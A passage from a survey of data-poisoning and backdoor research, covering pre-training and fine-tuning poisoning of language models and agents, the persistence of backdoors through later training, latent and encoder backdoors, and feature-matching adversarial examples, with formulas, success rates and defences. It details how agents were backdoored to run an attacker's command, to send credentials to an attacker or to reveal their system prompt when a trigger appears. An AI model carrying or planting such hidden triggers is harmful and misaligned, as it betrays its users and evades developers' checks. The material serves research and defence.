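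Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted this formula to the results, for $n$ examples in all and $\beta$ poisoned ones:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

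According to the formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers acknowledge that other formulas might fit about as well, but in any good fit, the number of poisoned examples needed would have to grow almost as slowly with dataset size.

They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate made much more difference than dataset size, with 20 poisoned examples enough at the highest setting and 90 needed at the lowest.

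### Clean training afterwards

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned a half-trained language model with 6.9 billion weights until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued training it on clean text alone. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poison. They also fine-tuned Llama with all the poison at the start, and the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

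Training that directly contradicts the backdoor works much faster. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers reduced the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But defenders can write such examples only if they know or guess what the backdoor does.

These findings are compatible with the claim that the amount of clean data hardly matters. In the 72 pre-training runs, the researchers spread the poisoned documents through almost all of training, so there was no long stretch of clean data at the end that could weaken the backdoor. They also did not give those 72 models the fine-tuning and preference training that a commercial model receives. Their result on how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor may therefore not apply to a backdoor that has to survive further training.

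### The dispute over share and number

A test with a more harmful behaviour supports the view that the number of poisoned examples is what matters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight agent, a model that acts by running commands and using other software. Their backdoor makes it send the user's login credentials to an attacker once the system date reaches a certain year. In 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

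No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and 750 were not enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 examples. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiment, so this is a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

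Backdoors were more likely to stay hidden when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. In those datasets, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. An attacker therefore has a reason to limit the share of poisoned examples, since too many make the backdoor more likely to activate in ordinary use.

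In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment with handwritten digits, they stamped 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled them all "7", and added correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network classified only 9.8% of stamped 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When they added 9,000 unstamped, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

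In the first dataset, every 0 was stamped and labelled "7". The network could fit those pictures by learning that the shapes of 0 to 4 mean "7", without using the patch. Once the plain pictures were added, that rule no longer fit the data. Gu and colleagues had both stamped and plain images from the start, because their method keeps the original of every image it stamps. Souly and colleagues included a similar contrast in the Llama experiment by matching each poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and that the model refused.

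The effect is large in language models too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers generated by a copy of it that had been instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up habits from the outputs of a copy of itself. Each request for a list mentioned the name Michael, which was the trigger. After this training, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists generated without the name or the German instruction, it answered in German for 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the clean data had to resemble them, since unrelated examples weakened the effect.

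A low share can thus help the attacker, which is hard to square with the older view that he needs to control a fixed percentage. But share does matter for poisoning without a trigger that aims to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction $\epsilon$ of the pre-training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

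$$\Delta \approx C \epsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the size of the model and the length of training. Here the poison competes with clean text over the same inputs, so more clean text does protect the model. A trigger avoids that competition.

The evidence suggests that the success of a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, but the number needed varies with the task. It took 50 to 90 examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German and around 1,000 to make an agent steal credentials. The experiments also used different models and training methods, so the gap does not measure how much harder the second behaviour is to teach.

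### Poisoned web text that makes an agent run a command

Most earlier pre-training poisoning experiments only made models produce text such as gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harmful action through pre-training data alone and have it survive all later training. They trained three models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main runs, 0.1% of these tokens (100 million) were poisoned.

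They then used clean training to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests on a computer's command line. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, and half of the main set was command-line work. The second was preference training on safety, and the last was reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. The attack succeeds if the agent issues one fixed command, which would download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

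The poison came in two designs. Demonstrations are invented conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Declarations are ordinary-looking technical documents that state that the trigger calls for the command. Declarations worked far better, even though demonstrations look more like what the agent will meet in use. For the 4-billion-weight model and the more effective trigger, the final success rate was 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations.

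Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of replying, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while a declaration teaches something more like a fact, which the later training does not correct. They did not test this explanation directly. Declarations are also harder to filter out because they aren't laid out like a chat transcript.

The rare trigger is a string that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger is any file path that includes a certain company's name. The victim's own computer may already contain such paths, so the attacker need not do anything after the poisoning. The models learned the general pattern, not just the specific paths in the poison. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.0% of the time on paths it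 had never seen and 92.2% of the time on paths from the poison.

These percentages are generous to the attacker. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if the command appeared in any of them. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, and that one success may be all the attacker needs. They also report how often a single try succeeds. After all the clean training, the results for declarations were as follows, in per cent:

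| Model size (weights) | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

With the ordinary trigger, the largest model runs the attacker's command about every second time. With the rare trigger it does so about once in 55 tries. If those tries were independent and every request equally vulnerable, 32 of them would produce at least one success in

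$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 44\%$$

of requests. The measured figure is 10.5%, so the successes must cluster on a small set of requests, and an attacker whose target makes other kinds of request could wait a long time.

Each figure in the table is an average over three training runs, whose results often differed. For the middle model and the ordinary trigger, the 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

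Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the 32-try rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of training. Before fine-tuning, it averaged only 30.2%, probably because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. A test of the pre-trained model could therefore have missed most of the danger. The finished agents scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary work. On harmless requests without the trigger, they issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries.

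### 250 documents and 2,500 documents

Hu and colleagues used far more poison in their main runs than Souly and colleagues did, but they also tried lower doses with the rare trigger. The lowest dose that still affected the largest model was 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment, but spread over 2,500 short documents instead of 250 long ones.

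After all the clean training, the command appeared at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests with the trigger. It appeared in 0.07% of individual tries, or about one in 1,400. The command never appeared on the same requests without the trigger, so the backdoor was real, but the effect was tiny and came from a single training run. Souly and colleagues had found that slightly less poison made their models break down completely into gibberish. However, they tested those models straight after pre-training and counted almost any nonsense as success, whereas an agent has to reproduce one exact command after three further stages of training. We cannot tell from these two experiments how much of the gap comes from the harder behaviour and how much from the later training.

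Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, with both triggers, and had no successes at any size they tested. This does not refute the earlier result, because their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. The number of documents is a loose measure of how much poisoned data was used when one document can be eight times as long as another.

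The low-dose runs cast some doubt on any simple rule. Each model read 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare trigger, and the final 32-try success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The poisoned share of the training data fell from 0.07% to 0.01% as the models and their datasets grew, but the success rate did not consistently rise or fall with it. The middle model's success rate was also higher than in the main experiment, where it averaged 4.0% after reading about ten times as much poisoned data. However, each low-dose result comes from one run, and runs with identical settings varied so much in the main experiment that chance could explain most of these differences.

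The effect of model size is just as unsettled. In the main experiment, the attack grew stronger with model size for both triggers. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had reported a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion weights as in one with 770 million. But *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) points to another experiment in the 2023 paper, in which the largest model, with 11 billion weights, was less affected by the poison than the smaller ones. Souly and colleagues found that size made little difference.

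None of these pre-training experiments used a model with more than 13 billion weights, and the largest model in the one that tested a harmful action had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, since they saw no sign of the trend levelling off. They also note that many developers now add a phase of training on high-quality text after pre-training, and nobody knows how that affects a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning a leading model's data more plausible but does not prove that so few documents could install a complex scheme for stealing information.

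Both teams also placed the poison directly in the training data. On the open web, a document first has to get past the crawler and the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) concluded that text posted in public discussion sections can feasibly get past both. Anthropic argues that getting text into the dataset, more than the number of documents needed, was always the attacker's main difficulty, because anyone who can get one page in can make that page longer.

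The command in the agent experiment was also a fixed string that the models could memorise. A coding agent that inserts a different, well-hidden flaw into each program it writes would be much harder to catch. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pre-training data could teach that behaviour as durably.

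## Backdoors planted in the weights of a pre-trained model

An attacker who publishes a model, or alters someone else's and passes it on, can train it himself with any data and loss function he chooses, so he doesn't have to get anything past a crawler or a data filter. His difficulty is that the builder who downloads the model will retrain at least part of it on clean data that the attacker never sees.

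An ordinary backdoor links the trigger to one of the model's outputs, but the builder discards the old output layer. When Gu and colleagues adapted their network from American to Swedish signs, the trigger sticker still disrupted its predictions but no longer produced any particular answer. The attacker may also want an answer that the public model doesn't have. For example, an attacker who wants a company's camera to mistake him for the finance director can't link a trigger to her label in a public face model that recognises only celebrities.

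### Tying the trigger to features

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, avoided both problems by linking the trigger to the target's features instead of to a label. They picked an inner layer, the $K_t$-th from the input, that the builder would probably freeze. They then changed the network so that any picture with the trigger produces nearly the same numbers at that layer as a picture of the target. They called this a latent backdoor because it has no effect on the model's answers until a builder adds the target as a class.

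The attack has five stages. The attacker starts with a clean public model, some photographs of the finance director and some of other people. He gives the model a new last layer with these people as its classes, then retrains it so that its features suit the task he expects the victim to have. Retraining matters most when that task differs from the model's original one, for example when the victim will adapt a face model to recognise irises.

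Next he computes the trigger. He fixes its place and shape (in the experiments, a square in the bottom right corner that covers 4% of the picture) and searches for the colours that solve

$$\min_t \sum_{x} \sum_{x_c} \big\| g_{K_t}(x + t) - g_{K_t}(x_c) \big\|^2$$

Here $g_{K_t}$ gives the features at layer $K_t$, $x$ runs over the attacker's pictures, $x + t$ is $x$ with the trigger stamped on it, and $x_c$ runs over the attacker's photographs of the director. At this stage the attacker changes only the trigger, not the network.

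In the third stage he keeps the trigger fixed and changes the weights. For each picture $x$ with its correct label $y$, he trains the model to reduce

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \, \big\| g_{K_t}(x + t) - \phi \big\|^2$$

where $\phi$ is the average of the director's features. The first term is the usual training loss and keeps the model accurate. The second pulls the features of triggered pictures towards the director's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Feature collision, the poisoning method of Shafahi and colleagues, also matches one picture's features to another's, but there the attacker can only change pixels. Here he can change the network as well, so one trigger can work on any picture.

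He then puts the original last layer back, so the model again recognises only celebrities and has no label for the director. Finally, he publishes the model with the advice to freeze at least the first $K_t$ layers. This advice would seem normal, since tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested training only the last layer.

Yao and colleagues state as a lemma that if the builder freezes at least the first $K_t$ layers and the target is one of the new classes, the trigger will work in the adapted model with high probability. The later layers then receive nearly the same numbers for a triggered picture as for a picture of the director, so a model that recognises her will usually label both as her. The argument depends entirely on those first layers staying frozen.

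The attacker wants $K_t$ to be as small as possible, because the backdoor then survives even if the builder freezes fewer layers. But early layers output very many numbers, about 25,000 in the face model, and the optimisation often failed there. In a 16-layer face network, the earliest layer that worked well was the 14th. Yao and colleagues think an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed at earlier layers.

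### Four tasks and a handful of photographs

They tested the attack on four tasks. In each, the attacker had no access to the victim's training data and used pictures from his own sources to try out the trigger. The columns for success and accuracy are in per cent:

| New task | Frozen layers | Photographs of the target | Attack success | Success with one photograph | Clean accuracy, infected model | Clean accuracy, clean model |
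|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits 5 to 9 | 3 of 4 | 45 | 96.6 | 46.6 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| 17 American traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 50 | 100 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Faces of 65 people | 14 of 16 | 45 | 100 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Irises of 520 people | 15 of 16 | 3 | 100 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

The attack was much weaker on digits than on faces when it used only one image of the target. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the face network being larger, which gives the attack more weights to adjust. Models that people download for transfer learning are usually large, so the face result is probably more representative of them.

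The attacker needs few pictures of other people. For faces, photographs of eight other people were enough for a 100% success rate, and photographs of two gave 83.6%. But the attack needs a computed trigger. When the researchers used random patterns on the traffic signs instead, success stayed below 20%.

Yao and colleagues describe the infected models' accuracy as comparable to that of clean ones. That is fair for three of the tasks, but accuracy on the face recognition task fell from 97.4% to 91.8%. A builder who had also tried a clean copy of the same public model would notice the drop, but one who had only the infected copy would have nothing to compare it with and might consider 91.8% good enough.

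In these tests, the attacker's pictures of the target came from the same collection as the victim's. Three further tests used photographs that a real attacker could get. In the traffic sign test, the researchers photographed American stop signs with their phones, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time. In the iris test, the victim's data were phone pictures of eight volunteers' eyes, while the attacker cropped the target's irises from five headshots found online. That attack succeeded 90.8% of the time.

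The last test simulated an attacker who wants to impersonate a future president. He collects ten headshots of each of nine leading politicians, plants a backdoor for one or more of them, and waits for somebody to add the election winner to a face recogniser. With one target, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. Success stayed close to 100% for up to three targets in the same model and fell to 60% with all nine. An attacker who doesn't know who will matter later can therefore target several people, though the attack becomes less reliable if he targets too many.

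### Four defences against the latent backdoor

Yao and colleagues tried four defences on the face task, beginning with two that other researchers had designed for ordinary backdoors. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that would move every picture into a given class, and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a trigger. It can't check the public model for this backdoor, because that model has no label for the target. On the adapted model, it reconstructed a pattern that looked quite different from the real trigger. Yao and colleagues suspect this is because Neural Cleanse searches all the way from pixels to labels, whereas the attacker's manipulation ends at an inner layer.

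Fine-Pruning removes the neurons that contribute least on clean pictures and then retrains the rest. Attack success started to fall only after a quarter of the neurons were removed, and by the time the defence worked, accuracy was below 11.5%. Blurring the input pictures worked somewhat better because the computed trigger is easily disrupted, but blurring enough to get attack success below 20% also reduced accuracy to below 65%.

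The fourth defence, training more layers than the attacker recommends, was by far the most effective. With the backdoor at layer 14, training any earlier layer cut attack success to 0%.

This defence can reduce accuracy for the people who most need transfer learning, those with little data. Accuracy in this experiment fell as the builder trained more layers on the same data. The company with the staff entrance has only 50 photographs of each employee, and Wang and colleagues saw accuracy collapse when they trained two extra layers on that many. The builder also doesn't know where the backdoor is. Yao and colleagues suggest that he attack his own copy of the model to find the earliest layer an attacker could reach, and then train from there. That works only if the real attacker has no more computing power than he does.

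### Encoders trained without labels

The latent backdoor attack needs labelled pictures from a task like the victim's. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) removes that requirement. It attacks image encoders that developers pre-train on unlabelled pictures and offer as a basis for many different classifiers. The attacker has a collection of unlabelled pictures and as few as one example of each target class, such as a picture of a truck.

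The attacker retrains the encoder to give triggered pictures features like those of the example truck, while keeping the features of the example truck and ordinary pictures as they were. The researchers then trained small classifiers on top of the encoder, as a victim would. Across six combinations of pre-training data and new task, the attack succeeded between 95.0% and 99.7% of the time. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point of normal, and on one task it went up.

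Some of these success rates include answers that a classifier would have given without a backdoor. On a set of house-number photographs, a classifier built on a clean encoder gave the attacker's chosen digit for 37.5% or 46.1% of triggered pictures, depending on the pre-training data, because that digit was the most common one. Success also depends heavily on the choice of example. One truck picture gave 99.73% success, while two others gave 11.64% and 0.23%. The attack works only if the victim's classifier recognises the example as a truck, which the attacker can't check in advance. Using all three pictures together gave 99.24% success.

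A single encoder can thus plant a backdoor in classifiers for several tasks, including tasks for which the attacker has no labelled data. But the victims in these tests used the encoder only as a frozen feature extractor, so training the classifiers did not alter its weights.

### When the victim trains every weight

Jin and colleagues re-ran the latent backdoor attack against victims who fine-tuned the whole model. On aerial photographs in 45 classes, the attack succeeded 2.26% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

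Language models posed this problem early, because builders commonly fine-tuned all their weights. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors in BERT, a language model from Google. Their triggers were rare words that make a classifier label a negative film review as positive, a toxic comment as harmless or spam as genuine mail. They assumed that the attacker doesn't know the victim's training settings but has either the victim's dataset or a similar one from another source.

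Kurita and colleagues added two things to ordinary backdoor training. The first is a penalty that applies whenever the victim's likely training steps would undo the backdoor. The second is a choice of starting numbers for the trigger word. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word, and fine-tuning hardly changes the list for a word that is rare in the victim's data. The attacker can therefore give a rare trigger word numbers typical of strongly positive words and expect them to change little during fine-tuning.

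With the victim's usual settings, these additions often made no difference on film reviews, because ordinary backdoor training already flipped every negative review in three of four tests. In the fourth, it flipped 14.5%, compared with 100% for the full method. The full method had a clearer advantage when the victim used a higher learning rate and smaller batches. It then flipped between 50.0% and 63.1% of negative reviews, compared with between 10.3% and 39.5% for ordinary backdoor training. Those settings weakened the backdoor without removing it, and they also lowered a clean model's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%.

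Spam was harder to disguise. The best result that left the filter working was 57.8%, perhaps because spam messages contain so many other signs that they are spam.

### Hiding in the parts that barely move

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) explored an idea close to that of frozen layers in vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. They fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how much the weights in each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce the robot's movements, even though they were not frozen.

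The INFUSE attack trains the backdoor into only the stable parts of the model. The trigger is an everyday object, such as a blue mug on the table. After clean fine-tuning on four groups of simulated tasks, INFUSE had an average success rate of 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA, an earlier attack. BadVLA assumes that the attacker can influence the victim's fine-tuning, so it was not designed for these conditions.

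A test within the same study is therefore better evidence for the idea. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of backdoor into the whole model, 42.2% of its effect survived by their measure. When they trained it only into the parts that change most, 10.8% survived, compared with the 95.3% that survived when they trained it only into the stable parts.

The attack counts as successful when the robot fails its task. The score compares how often the infected model and a clean model complete the task with the mug in view, with a deduction if the infected model also does worse without the mug. On a real robot arm, INFUSE scored 79.8%, but the clean model completed only 29.3% of the tasks. With the mug on the table, the infected model completed about 5%. The experiments show that an attacker can make a robot fail when a trigger appears, but not that the attacker can make it carry out a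 chosen harmful movement.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Someone who finds the trigger for any of these backdoors, by chance or through a good search, may expose the backdoor before any victim has adapted the model. Several later attacks therefore try to release a model in which the trigger does nothing until the victim's own fine-tuning on clean data activates the backdoor. According to Jin and colleagues, earlier attacks of this kind worked only if the new task closely resembled the old one or if part of the encoder stayed frozen.

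The *Poison-then-Hide* attack has three stages. The attacker first adapts several copies of the model as stand-ins for the victim's adapted model, and looks for a trigger that works on all of them but not on the original. The attacker then trains the encoder on the backdoor and the victim's likely task together, and finally trains it to stop responding to the trigger while keeping it close to the original model.

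On the aerial photographs, the released model gave the attacker's answer for 0.01% of triggered pictures. After the victim fine-tuned every weight on clean data, it did so for 87.05%, and its accuracy on clean pictures was 92.87%. Jin and colleagues think the attack works because the model learns the backdoor and the legitimate task in the same features, so training on the task doesn't erase the backdoor. In support, they found that the better the model had learned the task during poisoning, the more of the backdoor came back (a correlation of 0.54). But learning the task is not enough by itself, since an older attack, Hibernated Backdoor, had also reached 68% accuracy on the task before release but succeeded only 12.3% of the time after fine-tuning.

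The attacker has to guess the victim's task quite well. When the attacker prepared the attack on one collection of aerial photographs and the victim used another, the flip rate was still 87.46% for one type of network, and 48.91% and 39.74% for two others. When the attacker prepared it on photographs of house numbers and the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the flip rate fell to 0.04%, even though both datasets have the same ten digits as classes.

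Defences that seemed to remove the backdoor often did so only temporarily. Pruning the finished model lowered attack success to about 20% but also cut accuracy by about 30 points. When the researchers trained the pruned model on clean data to restore its accuracy, attack success rose again to 47.6%. Another method, which retrains the encoder to imitate a clean one, lowered attack success to below 4%, but it rose to as much as 47% after fine-tuning. The exception was a scanner made for one family of encoders, which found the backdoor in all five models it examined.

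A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning on an unrelated task without any of this preparation. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger. Once a message passed a certain length, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it. They planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on poisoned data for a coding task, not by editing weights, and then fine-tuned it to sort news articles. About 40% of the attack's success remained. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one that had never had a backdoor, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

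### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, propose a general explanation, based on two losses, for why some backdoors last. The benign loss measures how badly the model does on the victim's clean data, and the backdoor loss measures how badly it fails to do what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The victim's training optimizes only the benign loss.

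The gradient of a loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. One training step subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of the benign gradient $G_c$ from the weights $\theta$. If the backdoor loss $L_b$ has the gradient $G_b$, its value after the step is roughly

$$L_b(\theta - \eta G_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta \, G_b \cdot G_c$$

The last factor is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive if the victim's step also lowers the backdoor loss, and negative if the step raises it.

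Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.2, the step size is 0.01 and the inner product is −3. The step then adds 0.03 to the backdoor loss:

$$0.2 - 0.01 \times (-3) = 0.23$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so for a single triggered input the chance of the attacker's output falls from about 82% to 79%. Ten such steps would raise the loss to 0.5 and reduce the chance to 61%. If the backdoor started with a loss of 0.02, the chance would still be 73% after ten steps. If the inner product were +3, the victim's first step would instead strengthen the backdoor by lowering the loss from 0.2 to 0.17.

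Whether the backdoor survives thus depends on its initial strength and on whether the two gradients point in similar directions. Kurita and colleagues wrote down the same expansion in 2020, and their penalty applies when the inner product is negative. The formula also helps explain the other attacks. The inner product is a sum over the weights that the victim trains, so frozen weights add nothing to it. The stable parts of a robot model probably add little, as do the weights for a word that never appears in the victim's data.

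Zhan and colleagues tested the account on software-engineering agents. Their backdoor makes the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker when a certain comment appears in the code it is working on. They built many variants of one infected model, varying the strength of the backdoor or the agreement between the gradients, and gave each the same clean fine-tuning. Among variants with similar agreement, the weakest backdoors still succeeded 23% of the time afterwards, and the strongest up to 95%. Success also generally rose with agreement when strength was similar, though not at every step.

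They then used both factors to refine a backdoor before release. Their attacker knows what kind of work the agent will do but has none of the victim's data, so he estimates the benign gradient from similar tasks of his own. The victim in these tests applied supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The table shows attack success after each stage, in per cent:

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Refined backdoor, after fine-tuning | Refined backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
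|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

The ordinary backdoor worked every time before the victim's training began, so it was clean fine-tuning that removed most of it. Clean fine-tuning hardly weakened the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted with declarations in pre-training data. The refinement helped at every size and harmed the agents' performance no more than the ordinary backdoor did.

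Reinforcement learning barely changed both kinds of backdoor. In one test, with the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. However, the victim ran only 150 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 3,000 of fine-tuning, and used a learning rate a hundred times lower. According to the formula, fewer and smaller steps should damage a backdoor less, whatever the training method. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from any effect specific to reinforcement learning, and Zhan and colleagues don't identify the cause of the increases.

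The account also applies only to the next step, because both gradients change during training. For the refined 3-billion-weight model, the attacker estimated a slightly positive inner product, which implies that clean training would at first strengthen the backdoor. But after 3,000 steps, only 21% of attacks succeeded.

Planting the backdoor made the largest model noticeably worse at programming. The clean version solved 101 of 300 standard problems and the infected one solved 20, so a builder who knew the original's score would have good reason to be suspicious. Comparing scores would not expose the backdoor in the smaller models, because their clean versions solved none of the problems.

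A builder who doesn't suspect a backdoor can still weaken it by training for longer, but the choice of data seems to matter. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model for another 3,100 steps on examples it had already seen, attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. Another 3,100 steps on new examples then reduced it to 2%. The new examples also recorded failed attempts at programming tasks instead of successful ones, so their novelty may not fully explain the drop.

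## Adversarial examples built from the public pre-trained model

Data poisoning and backdoors require the attacker to change something before the builder finishes training. An attacker who cannot do that can still download the public model the builder used, study it, and alter the pictures he feeds to the adapted model.

With white-box access, computing an adversarial example is much like training a network. Training calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves the weights to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone, calculates how the loss would change with each pixel, and moves the pixels to raise it. The simplest method does this in one step:

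$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and every pixel's value goes up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. Each change is hard to see, but a photograph has many thousands of pixels, and all the changes push the model towards a mistake.

With black-box access, the attacker can't calculate these directions and has to estimate them from the model's answers. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, needed more than a million queries to run such an attack on a face recogniser. A company could stop an attack like that by limiting how often anyone can query the model.

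In transfer learning, the attacker is between these two positions. If he knows which public model the company with the staff entrance started from, he lacks only the weights of the last layer.

### Giving one picture the features of another

Wang and colleagues showed that the attacker can do without those weights. He needs a source picture, such as his own portrait, and a target picture, such as a photograph of the finance director. With $g_K$ for the output of the last frozen layer, he looks for

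$$\min_{x'} \; \big\| g_K(x') - g_K(x_t) \big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x_s) < P$$

where $x_s$ is the source, $x_t$ is the target and $d$ measures how different the altered picture looks from the source. The limit $P$ is the perturbation budget.

Wang and colleagues used a measure called DSSIM as $d$. It compares brightness, contrast and patterns among neighbouring pixels, and is 0 for identical pictures and at most 1. With a budget of 0.003, they could not see the alterations to faces. When they used the ordinary distance between pixel values instead, attacks with a similar success rate often left marks that looked like tattoos.

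The attacker runs the source picture through the public model, compares its features with the target's and adjusts the pixels to bring them closer. Whenever the changes exceed the budget, a penalty reduces them. Wang and colleagues repeated this 2,000 times for each pair of pictures, which took about two minutes on one graphics processor. The attacker sends nothing to the company's model until the picture is ready.

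The attacker can't see the later layers, but he doesn't need to, because they receive only the output of layer $K$. If the altered portrait's features at that layer exactly match those of the director's photograph, both images get the same label. In practice the budget rules out an exact match, so the attack works only if the remaining difference is too small to change the label. Feature collision solves nearly the same problem, but the attacker puts the altered picture into the training data.

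For an untargeted attack, the attacker tries five target images from different classes and keeps the altered image whose features are closest to its target's.

### How the form of adaptation affects success

Wang and colleagues attacked the most accurate adapted model for each of their four tasks. The face pairs were random, so the attack often had to make an actor pass for an actress. Success rates are in per cent:

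| New task | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7 | 95.35 |
| Flowers | none of 50 | 1.1 | 37.25 |

The attack does worse when the builder trains more layers. However, the tasks also differ in subject, perturbation budget and sometimes network, so the table alone can't show that the form of adaptation is the cause.

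Wang and colleagues obtained better evidence by aiming the attack at different layers of the same model. On the traffic-sign model, the attack succeeded most often at the tenth layer, the last frozen one. The adapted layers after it no longer matched the public copies, so the attacker was imitating the wrong features. Success also fell at earlier layers, which respond to lines and edges that are hard to imitate within the budget. On the face model, targeted success was above 88% from layer 13 upwards but only 1.2% at layer 10 and below.

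The 100% success rate of untargeted attacks on the iris model is weak evidence of the attack's strength, because the model was so sensitive to noise that almost any alteration made it fail, whichever layer the attack aimed at.

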